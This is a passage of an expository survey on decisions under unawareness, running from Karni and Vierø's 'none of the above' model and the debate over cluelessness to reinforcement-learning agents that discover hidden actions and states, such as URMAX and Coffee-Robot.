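| Closed-minded: she always dares | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded: she swerves when he dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The closed-minded Alice never gives a normal opponent a reason to dare, but she crashes into every crazy one. Her plan can also become impossible to follow, for example if she discovers a rule that forbids the move she planned.

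The open-minded Alice avoids the crash, but a normal opponent can exploit her. He dares because he foresees that she will then think of the crazy type and swerve. She gets −1 against him, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues also consider an agent who is open-minded except where this would let others exploit her. In the game of Chicken, she always dares, like the closed-minded agent, and crashes in the same cases. They show that no agent can always follow the plan that is best by her revised starting probabilities and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer the open-minded agent who follows the best plan and is sometimes exploited. Alice's payoffs support this preference if p really is 0.5, since she gives up 1 against a normal opponent to save 9 against a crazy one.

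Alice's choice then depends on p. If p is 0.05, even an open-minded Alice would keep daring. Macé and colleagues get 0.5 by treating the two types as equally likely, which they offer only as an unrealistic illustration, and they leave open how she should choose her new starting probabilities. Reverse Bayesianism could not determine p even if it held without exception, because Alice had thought of only one type of opponent and so has no old ratio between types to preserve.

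## How can an agent value possibilities it cannot name?

In the game of Chicken, Alice could not allow for a crazy opponent because she did not suspect that she was missing anything. An agent who suspects that she is missing something can include a *catch-all* in her reasoning, such as "something else happens", to cover whatever she has not thought of. To use it in a decision, she needs a probability for it and some idea of how good or bad it would be.

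### A consequence called "none of the above"

In Karni and Vierø's earlier theory of growing awareness, the agent acts as if her list of consequences were complete. Their *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014; final version 2017) adds a catch-all entry to the list, "none of the above", which may turn out to cover one unknown consequence, many or none.

Their example is a choice between two medicines for the same condition. One has been in use for some time, while the other is newly approved and did better in tests. The patient knows of two consequences, success and failure, and suspects that a medicine may also have long-term effects that nobody has thought of. With three possible results for each of the two medicines, there are 3² = 9 states:

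| | New medicine succeeds | New medicine fails | New medicine does something unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine succeeds | Describable | Describable | Partly describable |
| Old medicine fails | Describable | Describable | Partly describable |
| Old medicine does something unnamed | Partly describable | Partly describable | Not describable |

If long use has convinced her that the old medicine will not surprise her, she gives the whole bottom row a probability of zero, but she can still give some probability to the rest of the last column.

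Karni and Vierø want to infer the agent's probabilities and utilities from her choices, so they allow only bets that somebody could settle afterwards. Nobody could give her the unnamed consequence in a state where both medicines succeed, because nothing new would have turned up. But someone could promise to give her whatever new consequence turns up, if one does. Karni and Vierø assume that she can rank such promises alongside ordinary bets.

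We can then infer two numbers from her choices. Suppose she is indifferent between a bet that pays a prize if nothing new turns up and a lottery that pays the same prize with a known probability of 0.9. This means she gives a probability of 0.1 to something new turning up.

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, we can find the utility of the unnamed consequence from her preferences over what she would receive if something new turned up. If she is indifferent between the new thing and a lottery with a 0.3 chance of success and a 0.7 chance of failure, the new thing is worth 0.3. It can also be worse than failure. If she is indifferent between failure and a coin toss that yields either success or the new thing, the new thing is worth −1.

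An axiom called *separability* ensures that this method always gives the same number. Under this axiom, her ranking of what she might receive after a discovery does not depend on what she would receive without one. Karni and Vierø interpret a higher number as excitement about the unknown and a lower one as fear.

Adding "none of the above" to a standard decision table would not produce this result. In the standard theory, the agent must rank every consequence as something she could receive for certain, but receiving an unnamed thing for certain is meaningless if no such thing exists. The theory also takes the list of states as given, so it cannot represent the probability that the list of consequences will grow.

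### How bad would it have to be?

Suppose a safe act is worth 10. A risky act gives an outcome worth 12 with probability 0.9 and an unnamed outcome worth v with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × v = 10.8 + 0.1v, which is more than 10 only if v is above −8. At v = −8, the 0.1 chance of ending up 18 worse off than with the safe act offsets the 0.9 chance of ending up 2 better off.

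Someone with naive unawareness would see only the 12 and take the risky act. For everyone else, the answer depends heavily on the probability of something unnamed:

| Probability of something unnamed | The risky act is better if v is above |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −188 |
| 0.05 | −28 |
| 0.1 | −8 |
| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 8 |

The agent therefore sometimes needs to know only whether v is above or below the threshold, not its exact value.

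Karni and Vierø contrast their model with one that Simon Grant and John Quiggin published in 2015. In Grant and Quiggin's model, an unfavourable surprise is worse than any familiar consequence, and every act that could lead to one ranks below every act that is free of surprises, so an agent who expected a bad surprise would always take the safe act. In Karni and Vierø's model, she takes the risky act if v is −5, even though −5 is much worse than anything else in the example.

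The same calculation can test whether someone is aware of her unawareness. Suppose the patient thinks that the old medicine has a 0.6 chance of success and otherwise fails, while the new one has a 0.7 chance of success, a 0.2 chance of failure and a 0.1 chance of doing something she cannot name. If she had to bet on one of them succeeding, she would bet on the new one. But with success worth 1 and failure 0, the old medicine is worth 0.6 and the new one is worth 0.7 + 0.1v, so she takes the old one if v is below −1. If she thought that success and failure were the only possibilities, she would take the medicine she bet on.

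An agent's choices reveal a value for v, but not whether that value is sensible. In Karni and Vierø's model, the value may simply express an emotion. A patient who fears every new medicine equally has a low v for all of them, whether or not she knows anything about the one she is offered.

Past surprises are a better basis. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, credit this idea to Grant and Quiggin, who argue that when people intervene in the environment, the unexpected tends to be bad. Steele and Stefánsson would look at past surprises within narrower classes of decision. Someone considering a career change, for example, might infer that surprises in such cases are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad.

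This gives the patient a reason for her value of v, but she has to choose which past cases to count. New medicines in general may have a better record than new medicines of this type. Either record includes only the surprises that somebody noticed, so it may leave out slow or hidden harms.

### What a discovery leaves unnamed

An agent who names one unforeseen consequence still needs the catch-all, because there may be others. In the medicine example, the catch-all splits into the newly discovered consequence and whatever is still unnamed. There are now four consequences instead of three, so the number of states grows from 3² = 9 to 4² = 16.

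Suppose the patient gives the familiar states a total probability of 0.9 and the others 0.1. Doctors then discover a side effect that nobody had conceived, and she gives the states that involve it, but nothing still unnamed, a total probability of 0.06. Karni and Vierø allow her sense of her own ignorance to change in any direction:

| Her sense of ignorance | Familiar states | States with the new side effect | States with something still unnamed |
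|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.90 | None | 0.10 |
| It shrinks | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| It stays the same | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| It grows | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

As explorers mapped new parts of the Earth, fewer parts remained to discover, but the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA opened fields that people had not known they were ignorant of.

Reverse Bayesianism still fixes the probability ratios among the familiar states, and a parallel axiom does the same for the states that were not fully describable before. Neither determines how much probability moves from one group to the other. The axioms that link her preferences before and after the discovery do not constrain v either, so she may also become more or less afraid of what remains undiscovered.

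### Different acts, different unknowns

Karni and Vierø give the unnamed consequence the same utility whichever act leads to it. However, Vierø (2022) argues in *Lost in objective translation* that people expect different surprises from different acts. COVID-19 vaccine sceptics worried about harmful side effects that nobody had ever seen or heard of, while drug companies have often profited from good surprises. For example, sildenafil was in clinical trials for a different condition when an unexpected side effect led to its main use today, as Viagra.

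Suppose two risky acts each give 12 with probability 0.9 and something unnamed with probability 0.1. An agent expects the unnamed outcome to be worth 5 under the first act and −20 under the second. The first act is then worth 10.8 + 0.5 = 11.3 and the second 10.8 − 2 = 8.8, so she ranks the first above a safe act worth 10 and the second below it. If both unnamed outcomes had the same value v, both risky acts would be worth 10.8 + 0.1v, and no value of v would fit her choices. An observer who inferred her probabilities from her bets might wrongly conclude that she was irrational.

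Vierø's agent can divide "none of the above" into several unknowns, such as "something terrible" and "a minor inconvenience". In one example, the agent can get vaccinated or not, and the two known consequences are being healthy and being sick. An outside observer can describe 3² = 9 states, because each act can lead to either known consequence or to something unnamed. An agent who distinguishes a good surprise from a bad one has four consequences in mind and therefore 4² = 16 states. Four of these correspond to the observer's single state in which both acts lead to something unnamed.

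Bets can refer only to the observer's nine states, because other people can check whether something unlisted happened but not whether the agent had expected it to be terrible or how she feels about it now. A surprise she expected to be terrible may also turn out to be a minor inconvenience. Vierø gives conditions under which she still behaves as if she were maximising expected utility over the observer's states, with attitudes to the unknown that can differ between acts.

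This fits real choices better, but it makes v harder to justify. The agent now needs a reason for each of her values, and a general liking or fear of the unknown cannot explain why those values differ.

### Does meeting the unknown change attitudes to risk?

Karni and Vierø still assume that growing awareness leaves an agent's risk preferences unchanged, which lets them separate her attitude to the unknown from her attitude to ordinary risk. If encountering the unknown made her more cautious about everything, it would be much harder to tell from her choices what value she gave to v.

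In an experiment by Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, participants chose repeatedly between sure outcomes and a lottery. The experiment had three phases, and phases 1 and 3 were the same for everyone. In phase 2, one group had a standard lottery, and four other groups had lotteries of these kinds:

- one with outcomes they knew they were unaware of, where they knew how many outcomes there were;
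- one with outcomes they knew they were unaware of, where they did not know how many there were;
- one with some outcomes they did not suspect they were missing;
- one that was ambiguous.

According to Karni and Vierø, Ma and Schipper's results gave no grounds for rejecting the assumption that risk preferences stay the same. This does not show that the assumption is true, and Ma and Schipper call the result preliminary.

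In a 2016 study by Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov, more than 500 participants made 32 choices between a sure outcome and a lottery. In the first 16 rounds, some knew everything about the lottery, some knew the outcomes but not the probabilities, and some had imperfect knowledge of both. The last 16 rounds were identical for everyone, but in those rounds participants who had started with very imperfect knowledge chose high-variance lotteries less often than the others and low-variance lotteries more often.

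Ma and Schipper suggest another explanation for this caution. In the later rounds, the participants may have suspected that some outcomes were still hidden from them. They would then have treated an ordinary lottery as if it contained an unnamed outcome, and their choices would reflect a low v, not a new attitude to risk.

The third experiment gives this explanation some support. In *Unawareness and risk taking*, Araujo and Piermont (2023) gave participants a task whose solutions were hard to find but easy to verify, and also had them make choices under risk. Augusto de Araujo and Piermont (2019) registered an online version on a public trial database as *Unawareness and risk*. Its treatments differed mainly in whether the lottery description used the context of the task or neutral terms.

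Greater exposure to unawareness did not affect risk-taking by itself. But participants were more cautious when the description of the lottery matched the task than when it was neutral in the treatments with more unawareness, but not in the control treatment. People may therefore stay suspicious in situations that resemble the one where they missed something, without becoming more cautious in general. The result does not show how bad they expected the missing thing to be.

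### Experiences that one has to have first

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some outcomes cannot have a value in advance for the person who is choosing. Her main example is the decision to have a child. As Steele and Stefánsson set out the argument, it has three steps:

1. How good it would be for someone to become a parent depends partly on what being a parent is like for her.
2. She can find out what it is like only by becoming a parent.
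3. She therefore cannot value the outcome beforehand, and the principles of rational choice give her no guidance.

Paul supports the second step with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Other people can tell her a lot about seeing colour, but she cannot fully appreciate the experience until she has it. Paul calls such experiences *transformative*. They can also change what a person cares about, which makes planning even harder.

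Steele and Stefánsson accept the first two steps for at least some people, but not the third. They conclude that the prospective parent in Paul's argument is unaware of what the possible experiences are. Her uncertainty would be ordinary if she merely did not know which of several familiar experiences she would have, and not very unusual if she could not give those experiences precise probabilities.

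Having a child could expand her awareness, for example by introducing her to a kind of exhaustion in which she can still function reasonably well. It could also refine her awareness, if she realised that her enjoyment of other people's company depends on how sociable her child is. Before she decides, she can add a catch-all column to her decision table to represent what she is unaware of.

To value that column, she can ask how she would judge its contents if she were more aware but otherwise the same. Steele and Stefánsson's principle of *Awareness Reflection* requires her present value for an outcome, on the assumption that her more aware self would give it a certain value, to equal that value. If she is unsure what her more aware self would think, she can take an average weighted by probability:

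v = P(v₁) × v₁ + P(v₂) × v₂ + …

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the values she might give the outcome once she is more aware. The formula applies if she is sure that her awareness will grow and nothing else about her will change, expects her probabilities for the events to stay the same, and does not mind which values she ends up with.

In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky act, suppose she thinks that her more aware self would value the unnamed outcome as follows:

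| | Chance of −20 | Chance of 0 | Chance of 10 | v | Value of the risky act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of probabilities | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −4 | 10.4 |
| Second set of probabilities | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −11 | 9.7 |

She takes the risky act with the first set and the safe act worth 10 with the second. In both cases, she can choose without knowing what the unnamed outcome is.

This seems a good reply to Paul's third step, because a person can have evidence about how much she will value an experience without knowing what it is like. If most people who resemble her are glad they had children, she has some reason to expect that she would be too. Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at similar people who are more aware, and at one's own earlier decisions. But the reply requires finding people who are similar in the right ways, and the two rows of the table show how much can depend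 on the probabilities.

They regard a general attitude to the unknown, like the one in Karni and Vierø's model, as a last resort. Such an attitude reduces everything in the catch-all column to the experience of being surprised, but a prospective parent presumably cares about much more than that.

The reply works less well for experiences that change a person's basic values. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she should defer only to future selves who have become more enlightened, and that she must think she has at least some chance of becoming one. But if the chance is small, she would be basing her decision on a future she does not expect.

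Strictly, Awareness Reflection does not require the agent to have a value for the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson note in passing that the principle should require only that her present value be neither higher nor lower than her more aware one, and an undefined present value meets this condition. The principle therefore gives her a way to reach a value for v but leaves open whether she already has one.

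### Can altruists compare total consequences?

An *impartial altruist* wants to do what is best for everyone affected, however distant they are in space and time. Many consequences of her acts will be ones that she has never thought of. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that this leaves her without any reason to prefer one act to another on the basis of their total consequences. The argument appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. It has three premises:

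- *Normative*: to prefer A to B on impartial altruistic grounds, she must have reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
- *Conceptual*: if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no reason to expect that A's value would be higher than B's, lower or equal. She should not settle the matter with a precise number or a best guess.
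- *Empirical*: because of unawareness, among other things, people's understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is that coarse.

The safe and risky acts illustrate the conceptual premise. Suppose the agent has no reason to favour any value of v between −30 and 20 over the rest. The risky act is then worth anything from 7.8 to 12.8, while the safe act is worth 10. On the *maximality rule*, she may prefer one act only if it is better on every reasonable evaluation, so she may not prefer either. Adding 1 to the value of the risky act changes its range to 8.8 to 13.8, which still includes 10, so she still may not prefer it. The acts are therefore incomparable for her rather than equally good, since a small improvement would break a tie.

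DiGiovanni disputes the natural assumption that unknown good and bad consequences cancel out on average. An agent who doesn't know whether they are good or bad overall has no reason to think that they balance exactly. Discovering one new consequence would also give her evidence about the others she was missing, so she would no longer expect them to balance.

The argument does not imply that nothing matters, since the altruist can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate. It also does not apply to everyday goals, where people understand the relevant causes much better. DiGiovanni applies it only when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details.

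### Reaching the verdict indirectly

An altruist might not have to work out the total consequences herself. Evidence of what an idealised evaluator would conclude could be enough, much as a patient can trust a specialist whose reasoning she cannot follow. DiGiovanni considers a version of this objection on which people's intuitions about which acts are best are at least slightly better than chance. An intuition in favour of A would then be some evidence that the idealised evaluator would favour A, which might be enough to justify choosing A.

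DiGiovanni answers that nobody has direct evidence that such intuitions about total consequences are reliable. Forecasters have some success with near-term events, but the possibilities people think of are a biased sample, and it is unclear how to weigh these facts against each other. Steele and Stefánsson's method has the same difficulty. If the altruist cannot justify assigning the −20 outcome a probability of 0.3 rather than 0.6, averaging over the verdicts of a more aware self will not determine which act she should choose.

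This reply is strongest for effects in the distant future, which nobody has been able to check, and weaker where there is a record of past effects, as there is for medicines and perhaps for parenthood.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* makes a different objection, that a question can be very hard without being impossible to judge reasonably after careful investigation. DiGiovanni describes the empirical premise as largely a claim about people's actual situation, so the argument need not rule out future progress. But it must still show that every current judgement about total consequences is arbitrary, which is a very strong claim.

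The Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument in 2026. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, it attracted 76 essays, and none of them significantly changed the minds of the judges, who included DiGiovanni. Aldred and Tremlett list an essay by Elliott Thornley as the winner. Thornley argues that the maximality rule itself sometimes justifies a preference. Suppose there are two reasonable ways to evaluate three acts:

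| Act | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

No two of A, B and C are comparable, but the coin toss is better than C on both evaluations, so the altruist is justified in preferring the toss to C. This would refute the claim that she can never justify a preference, if she can identify acts like C in practice. It does not help her choose between A and B. One judge objected that being best on one reasonable evaluation is weak support for an act, because the same act might look terrible on another.

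Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed that preferences could come in degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two acts' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The risky act's range of 7.8 to 12.8 has a midpoint of 10.3 and a half-width of 2.5, so she prefers it to the safe act to a degree of (10.3 − 10) / 2.5 = 0.12. A judge worried that the edges of such ranges are too vague for this. If v might be as low as −50, the risky act's range starts at 5.8 and its midpoint falls to 9.3, so she prefers the safe act under the formula.

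### A simulation of precise and imprecise agents

*The Learning Trap*, another entry to the competition, tested how such agents would do over time in three models. Forum user dan.pandori (2026), who posted it, discloses that the AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and reports having reproduced the results.

In the first, an agent can choose among ten projects or do nothing, at each of 500 steps. The true value of each project comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0, so about half are harmful, and doing nothing is worth 0. Choosing a project gives the agent noisy information about its value. The essay gives these average totals over 300 runs:

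| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | It starts with a single set of probabilities and updates them | About 661 |
| Imprecise, picks freely | It chooses at random among options that no other option clearly beats | About 670 |
| Imprecise, defaults to doing nothing | It chooses a project only if even its worst reasonable estimate is above 0 | 0 |

The agent that defaulted to doing nothing never chose a project, so it learned nothing that could change its estimates. The agent that picked freely started with the same estimates but learned from its choices, and by the end only one option remained. dan.pandori concludes that incomparability does very little harm unless the agent treats it as a reason to do nothing.

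In the second model, an agent makes one choice and gets no feedback. A precise agent's best guess did no better than a coin toss, which agrees with DiGiovanni's view of such cases.

In the third model, staying in a familiar field is worth 1 per step. The agent learns how an unfamiliar field works by entering it. With probability p, the new field is worth 2 per step from then on. Otherwise, the agent suffers a single loss of 50 and goes back to the familiar field. Over T steps, exploring is better on average if p is above 51 / (T + 51), which is 0.34 for 100 steps and 0.09 for 500. An agent who knows only that p lies between 0.15 and 0.9 should explore if she has 500 steps, because exploring is better for every value in that range.

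DiGiovanni replied in the comments that the argument gives no more reason to do nothing than to do anything else. Learning about some new considerations is also much easier than learning about all the ones that determine whether an act is good overall. And an altruist does not know how many steps she has. With p at 0.15, exploring is better only if there are more than 289 steps, so the two policies are incomparable again if she cannot rule out a shorter future.

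The simulated agents also face an easier problem than the one in DiGiovanni's argument. In the first model, they know all ten projects from the start and are unsure only how good each one is. In the third, the agent knows that the unfamiliar field has two possible outcomes and what each would be worth. She is uncertain about the field but not unaware of anything in it, in this report's sense. The essay acknowledges that real unawareness includes possibilities that people lack the concepts to recognise even when they meet them.

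## How can an artificial agent learn when it does not know all its actions?

Most research on learning by artificial agents assumes that the agents know all their actions from the start, as the simulated agents in *The Learning Trap* do. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) drops this assumption and works out when an agent can still learn to act well.

"MDP" stands for *Markov decision process*, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing situation. A test problem called Coffee-Robot, which Innes and Lascarides (2019) use in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, shows how it works. A robot has to buy coffee at a café and bring it to its owner, and it gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. The model has these parts:

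- A *state* describes the situation at one moment. Six yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is raining and whether the robot has coffee, give 2⁶ = 64 states.
- The *actions* are moving, buying coffee, delivering it and getting an umbrella.
- The *transition probabilities* give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to another. They depend only on the current state and the action, and not on what happened earlier.
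- The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, such as a high number when the owner gets the coffee.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected reward over time. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards and estimates them by trying its actions. But a robot will never try "get an umbrella" if that is not on its list of actions.

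### An action that reveals other actions

In Halpern and colleagues' model, the agent starts out aware of only some of the states and actions. It can wander into a new state and then learn about it with standard methods. It cannot discover new actions this way, so the model adds a special *explore* action, available in every state, that may reveal an action the agent was unaware of. Exploring could mean thinking about a chess position or pressing buttons in an unfamiliar video game. The model gives only the chance that exploring succeeds, not how the agent comes to conceive of the new action.

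Exploring makes sense only for an agent with awareness of unawareness. A naively unaware agent would just choose the best of the actions it knows about.

D(j, t) is the probability that the agent discovers an action on try t if j actions are hidden and the first t − 1 tries have failed. It may rise with t, as when someone feels for the power button on a new phone and has less surface left to check after each try. It stays constant if each try is a random test. It may fall for someone looking for a proof, who has more reason to doubt that one exists after each failure.

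### How fast can the chance of discovery fall?

Suppose there is one state and one hidden action. The probability that the action is still hidden after t tries is the product of the chances of failure:

(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, t))

If the chance of discovery on try t is 1/(t + 1), the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which equals 1/(t + 1). This shrinks towards zero, so an agent that keeps exploring finds the action eventually with probability 1. If the chance is 1/(t + 1)², the product is (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)), which never falls below 1/2. The action then stays hidden forever with probability 1/2, however long the agent explores. Two more cases show how much the speed of learning can vary:

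| Chance of discovery on try t | Probability that the action is still hidden after t tries | Tries needed for a 90% chance of discovery | Tries needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0.9ᵗ | 22 | 44 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1/(t + 1) | 9 | 99 |
| Falls slightly faster than 1/(t + 1) | 1/(1 + ln(t + 1)) | About 8,100 | About 10⁴³ |
| 1/(t + 1)² | (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)) | Impossible | Impossible |

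Halpern and colleagues prove that whether the agent can learn to act near-optimally depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … If the sum is infinite, then for any margin ε and any risk δ, the agent can learn to act so that its average reward eventually comes within ε of the best policy's, with probability at least 1 − δ. No algorithm can guarantee this if the sum is finite, no single try is certain to succeed, and a hidden action would improve on what the agent can already do.

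Because 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, the probability that the action is still hidden is at most e raised to minus the sum of the chances of discovery. This bound goes to zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the product of the chances of failure stays above some positive number.

The theorem uses the chance of finding a hidden action when only one is hidden, because the agent has to allow for a state where only one is missing. If the agent knows there is only one state, the relevant chance is that of finding a hidden action given the actual number hidden.

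More information about the problem does not help. In the example with one hidden action, the agent may know that exactly one action is missing and that it gives a reward of r₂, while the familiar action gives only r₁. If the chance of discovering the missing action is 1/(t + 1)², the agent's expected reward still cannot exceed the average of r₁ and r₂.

Knowing how many actions exist can matter if discovery becomes less likely as more actions are hidden, an odd case that Halpern and colleagues normally exclude. Suppose that with j actions hidden, try t finds one with probability D(j, t) = 1/(t + j) if all earlier tries failed. The first t tries then all fail with probability j/(t + j). An agent that knows at most 100 actions are hidden can be 99% sure of finding one within 9,900 tries, if there are any. An agent that knows no upper limit can never be this confident, because many more actions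 could be hidden. After 100 failures, for example, there could be 900 hidden actions, and the chance of failing that many times would have been 90%.

### The algorithm

Halpern and colleagues' algorithm, URMAX, is based on an earlier one called R-MAX, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, for agents that know all their actions. R-MAX works by optimism:

1. The agent assumes that every action it has not yet tried often enough in a given state brings the highest possible reward.
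2. It works out the best policy on that assumption and follows it.
3. Once it has tried an action often enough in a state, it replaces the optimistic assumption with the results it has observed and works out a new policy.

The optimistic policy either earns a near-optimal reward or leads the agent to actions it still needs to learn about. The number of combinations of state and action is finite, so the learning eventually ends.

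URMAX stops exploring in a state for good after K₀ tries, by setting the reward for exploring there to minus infinity. K₀ is the smallest number of tries for which the chances D(1, t) add up to at least ln(4N/δ), where N is an upper limit on the number of states. If the state has a hidden action, the probability that the agent misses it in K₀ tries is at most δ/(4N).

For example, if N = 1 and δ = 0.04, the chances have to add up to ln 100, or about 4.6. The agent stops after 47 tries if the chance of discovery is always 0.1, and after 152 if it is 1/(t + 1).

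The agent does not need to know how many states and actions there are, or the highest possible reward. It starts with low guesses and keeps raising them. Between rounds, it follows its latest policy long enough that further learning hardly lowers its average reward.

URMAX learns in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. Polynomial-time learning is possible exactly when there are constants m₁ > 0 and m₂ such that the first T chances add up to at least m₁ ln T + m₂ for every T. A constant chance and a chance of 1/(t + 1) both meet this condition. The chances in the third row of the table have an infinite sum but do not meet it, and the number of tries in that case grows exponentially with 1/δ.

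URMAX takes the chances D(1, t) as an input, but it is hard to see how an agent could estimate its chance of finding something it cannot conceive. The estimate is easier when the agent explores by testing items at random from a finite list. Halpern and colleagues give the example of learning to fly a helicopter, where the designer can reduce the possible control movements to a finite set and the chance of finding a useful one stays constant.

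### A robot that learns to walk

In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2016) tested the approach on a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joint motors. The robot started in the middle of an arena with a five-metre radius and had to reach the edge. Its reward was the distance it gained from the centre.

An action was a sequence of four joint positions lasting about half a second. On the finer of two grids, each of six important joints had three possible positions, which gives (3⁶)⁴, or about 282 billion, sequences. Most of them make the robot fall over. Exploring meant testing sequences to find useful ones, which move the robot without making it lose control. In a third run, a human expert provided hints in advance, including a ready-made way of standing up and a rough order of movements for walking:

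| Method | Possible sequences | Useful actions found in 24 hours | Best average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing, coarse grid | About 17 million | 131 | 0.043 |
| Random testing, fine grid | About 282 billion | 89 | 0.068 |
| Expert's hints, with finer ankle positions | About 6.6 trillion | 180 | 0.084 |

The robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling, and the best was a backwards walk. Rong and colleagues give its speed as 0.084 metres per second, compared with 0.341 for the best known gait of this type of robot. A simpler method, which looked for useful actions and repeated each one, found a single stable gait at 0.0058 metres per second. Trying random sequences produced no stable gait. But each method had only one run, so the differences between them could partly be luck.

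The robot's unawareness was also fairly mild. Its software could generate all 282 billion sequences, but it did not know which were useful. That is closer to uncertainty than to Hal's position, because everything the robot discovered was built from joint positions its designers had given it. Halpern and colleagues suggest treating the designer as the unaware one, since nobody can foresee every movement a robot might need on uneven rocks.

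### Learning from an expert

Some gaps are much harder to fill by trial and error. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that grows barley and has a good idea of the best seeds and fertiliser. One year the crop is deformed, and a neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent had no concept of fungus and would probably never have discovered it by planting more barley. It now has to add fungus as a variable and applying fungicide as an action, and work out how they affect everything else.

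They tested such an agent on ten randomly generated problems with 21 yes-or-no variables, seven of which were actions. The agent usually began aware of just two variables and learned from 3,000 pieces of evidence, a mixture of its own trials and an expert's messages. The table gives the average reward it was still losing per decision at the end, on a scale where rewards ran from 0 to 50:

| Agent | Problem where the main agent did best | Problem where it did worst |
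|---|---|---|
| Aware of all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Main agent: adds variables and keeps what it has learned | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Adds variables but resets its estimates each time | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Never adds a variable | 1.85 | 3.05 |

The main agent ended with a clearly better policy than the agent that never added a variable. But in the first problem its total reward was less than 1% higher, and each message from the expert used up one of its trials.

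Innes and Lascarides extended the method to Markov decision processes. Their expert knows the whole problem and never makes a mistake, but offers information only when the agent is doing badly or asks a question. The agent can discover what it is missing in three ways:

- *Better actions*: if the agent performs badly enough, the expert names an action that would have been better, which may be one the agent has never heard of.
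- *Conflicting advice*: the expert recommends different actions in two states that look identical to the agent. The agent infers that it is missing a variable and asks which one differed.
- *Unexpected rewards*: the agent cannot explain its rewards with the variables it knows, so it asks for another one that affects them.

In Coffee-Robot, for example, the expert might recommend getting the umbrella on one trip but not on another. A robot with no concept of rain would see no difference between the trips, but if it asked the expert about them, the expert might mention rain.

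When the agent learns of a new variable, it splits each old hypothesis about what influences what into a version without the variable and a version with it. In the experiments, the version without it got 90% of the hypothesis's probability and the version with it got 10%, so a hypothesis with a probability of 0.6 would become two, with 0.54 and 0.06. The old hypotheses keep their relative probabilities, as in reverse Bayesianism, which Innes and Lascarides cite as a parallel.

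The robot in Coffee-Robot began with one action, moving, and one variable, whether its owner had coffee. It soon learned the best policy, faster than a version that started again after each discovery. The results were similar in a larger problem called Factory, with 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action. There the agent had to shape, paint and connect parts, but at first it treated connecting them as the only goal.

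Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's long-run loss falls within the expert's tolerance, provided every variable affects the best policy. But an agent can meet this standard while still unaware of an action. With a very tolerant expert, the coffee robot typically never learned that it could get an umbrella, because its policy without one was good enough.

### Who decides what a hidden action is worth?

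In Halpern and colleagues' model, the reward function covers every action the agent could perform, including the hidden ones. The hidden action in their example has a reward of r₂ before the agent is aware of it, just as phone z has a utility of 2 in Piermont's model before Hal hears of it. The agent may even know the value of r₂ in advance. A mathematician can know that a proof of a famous conjecture would be very valuable without knowing how the proof goes, but this is a preference for the proof under a description.

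The other models also fix the rewards from the start. Distance from the centre determined the value of walking backwards before the robot had found any gait. In Coffee-Robot and Factory, the true reward function depends on variables the agent is initially unaware of, and the agent only has to find out which ones. These models therefore explain how an agent discovers an action and learns its reward, but they assume that the reward already exists.

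In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) keep the set of actions fixed but let the agent reach states it was unaware of. The agent initially gives a new state the average value of the states it already knows, then corrects that value as it learns. If the known states are worth 4, 6 and 8, the new one starts at 6.

Zhu and colleagues call this average noninformative, but they make a substantial assumption, the *homeland condition*, to prove that the agent learns efficiently. Under this condition, with high probability, no undiscovered state is better than the average known one. They also assume that any action can lead from any state to any other with at least a small probability. The agent then very probably discovers every state within the first √T of its T rounds, or 100 rounds out of 10,000. Neither assumption seems safe when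 the best states may be hard to reach. The model again includes the true rewards of the new states from the beginning.

*Unintended Consequences* (2026) considers an agent who suspects that her causal models are incomplete. She estimates how likely an action is to produce evidence that none of them can explain, and assigns a subjective value, v\*, to learning something unforeseeable. This can give her a reason to take an action with a low payoff when nothing better is available. Like Karni and Vierø's value for "none of the above", v\* is attached to a description. She can use it to decide whether to explore, but not to rank what she finds.

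## What does a reward function say about outcomes its designer never conceived?

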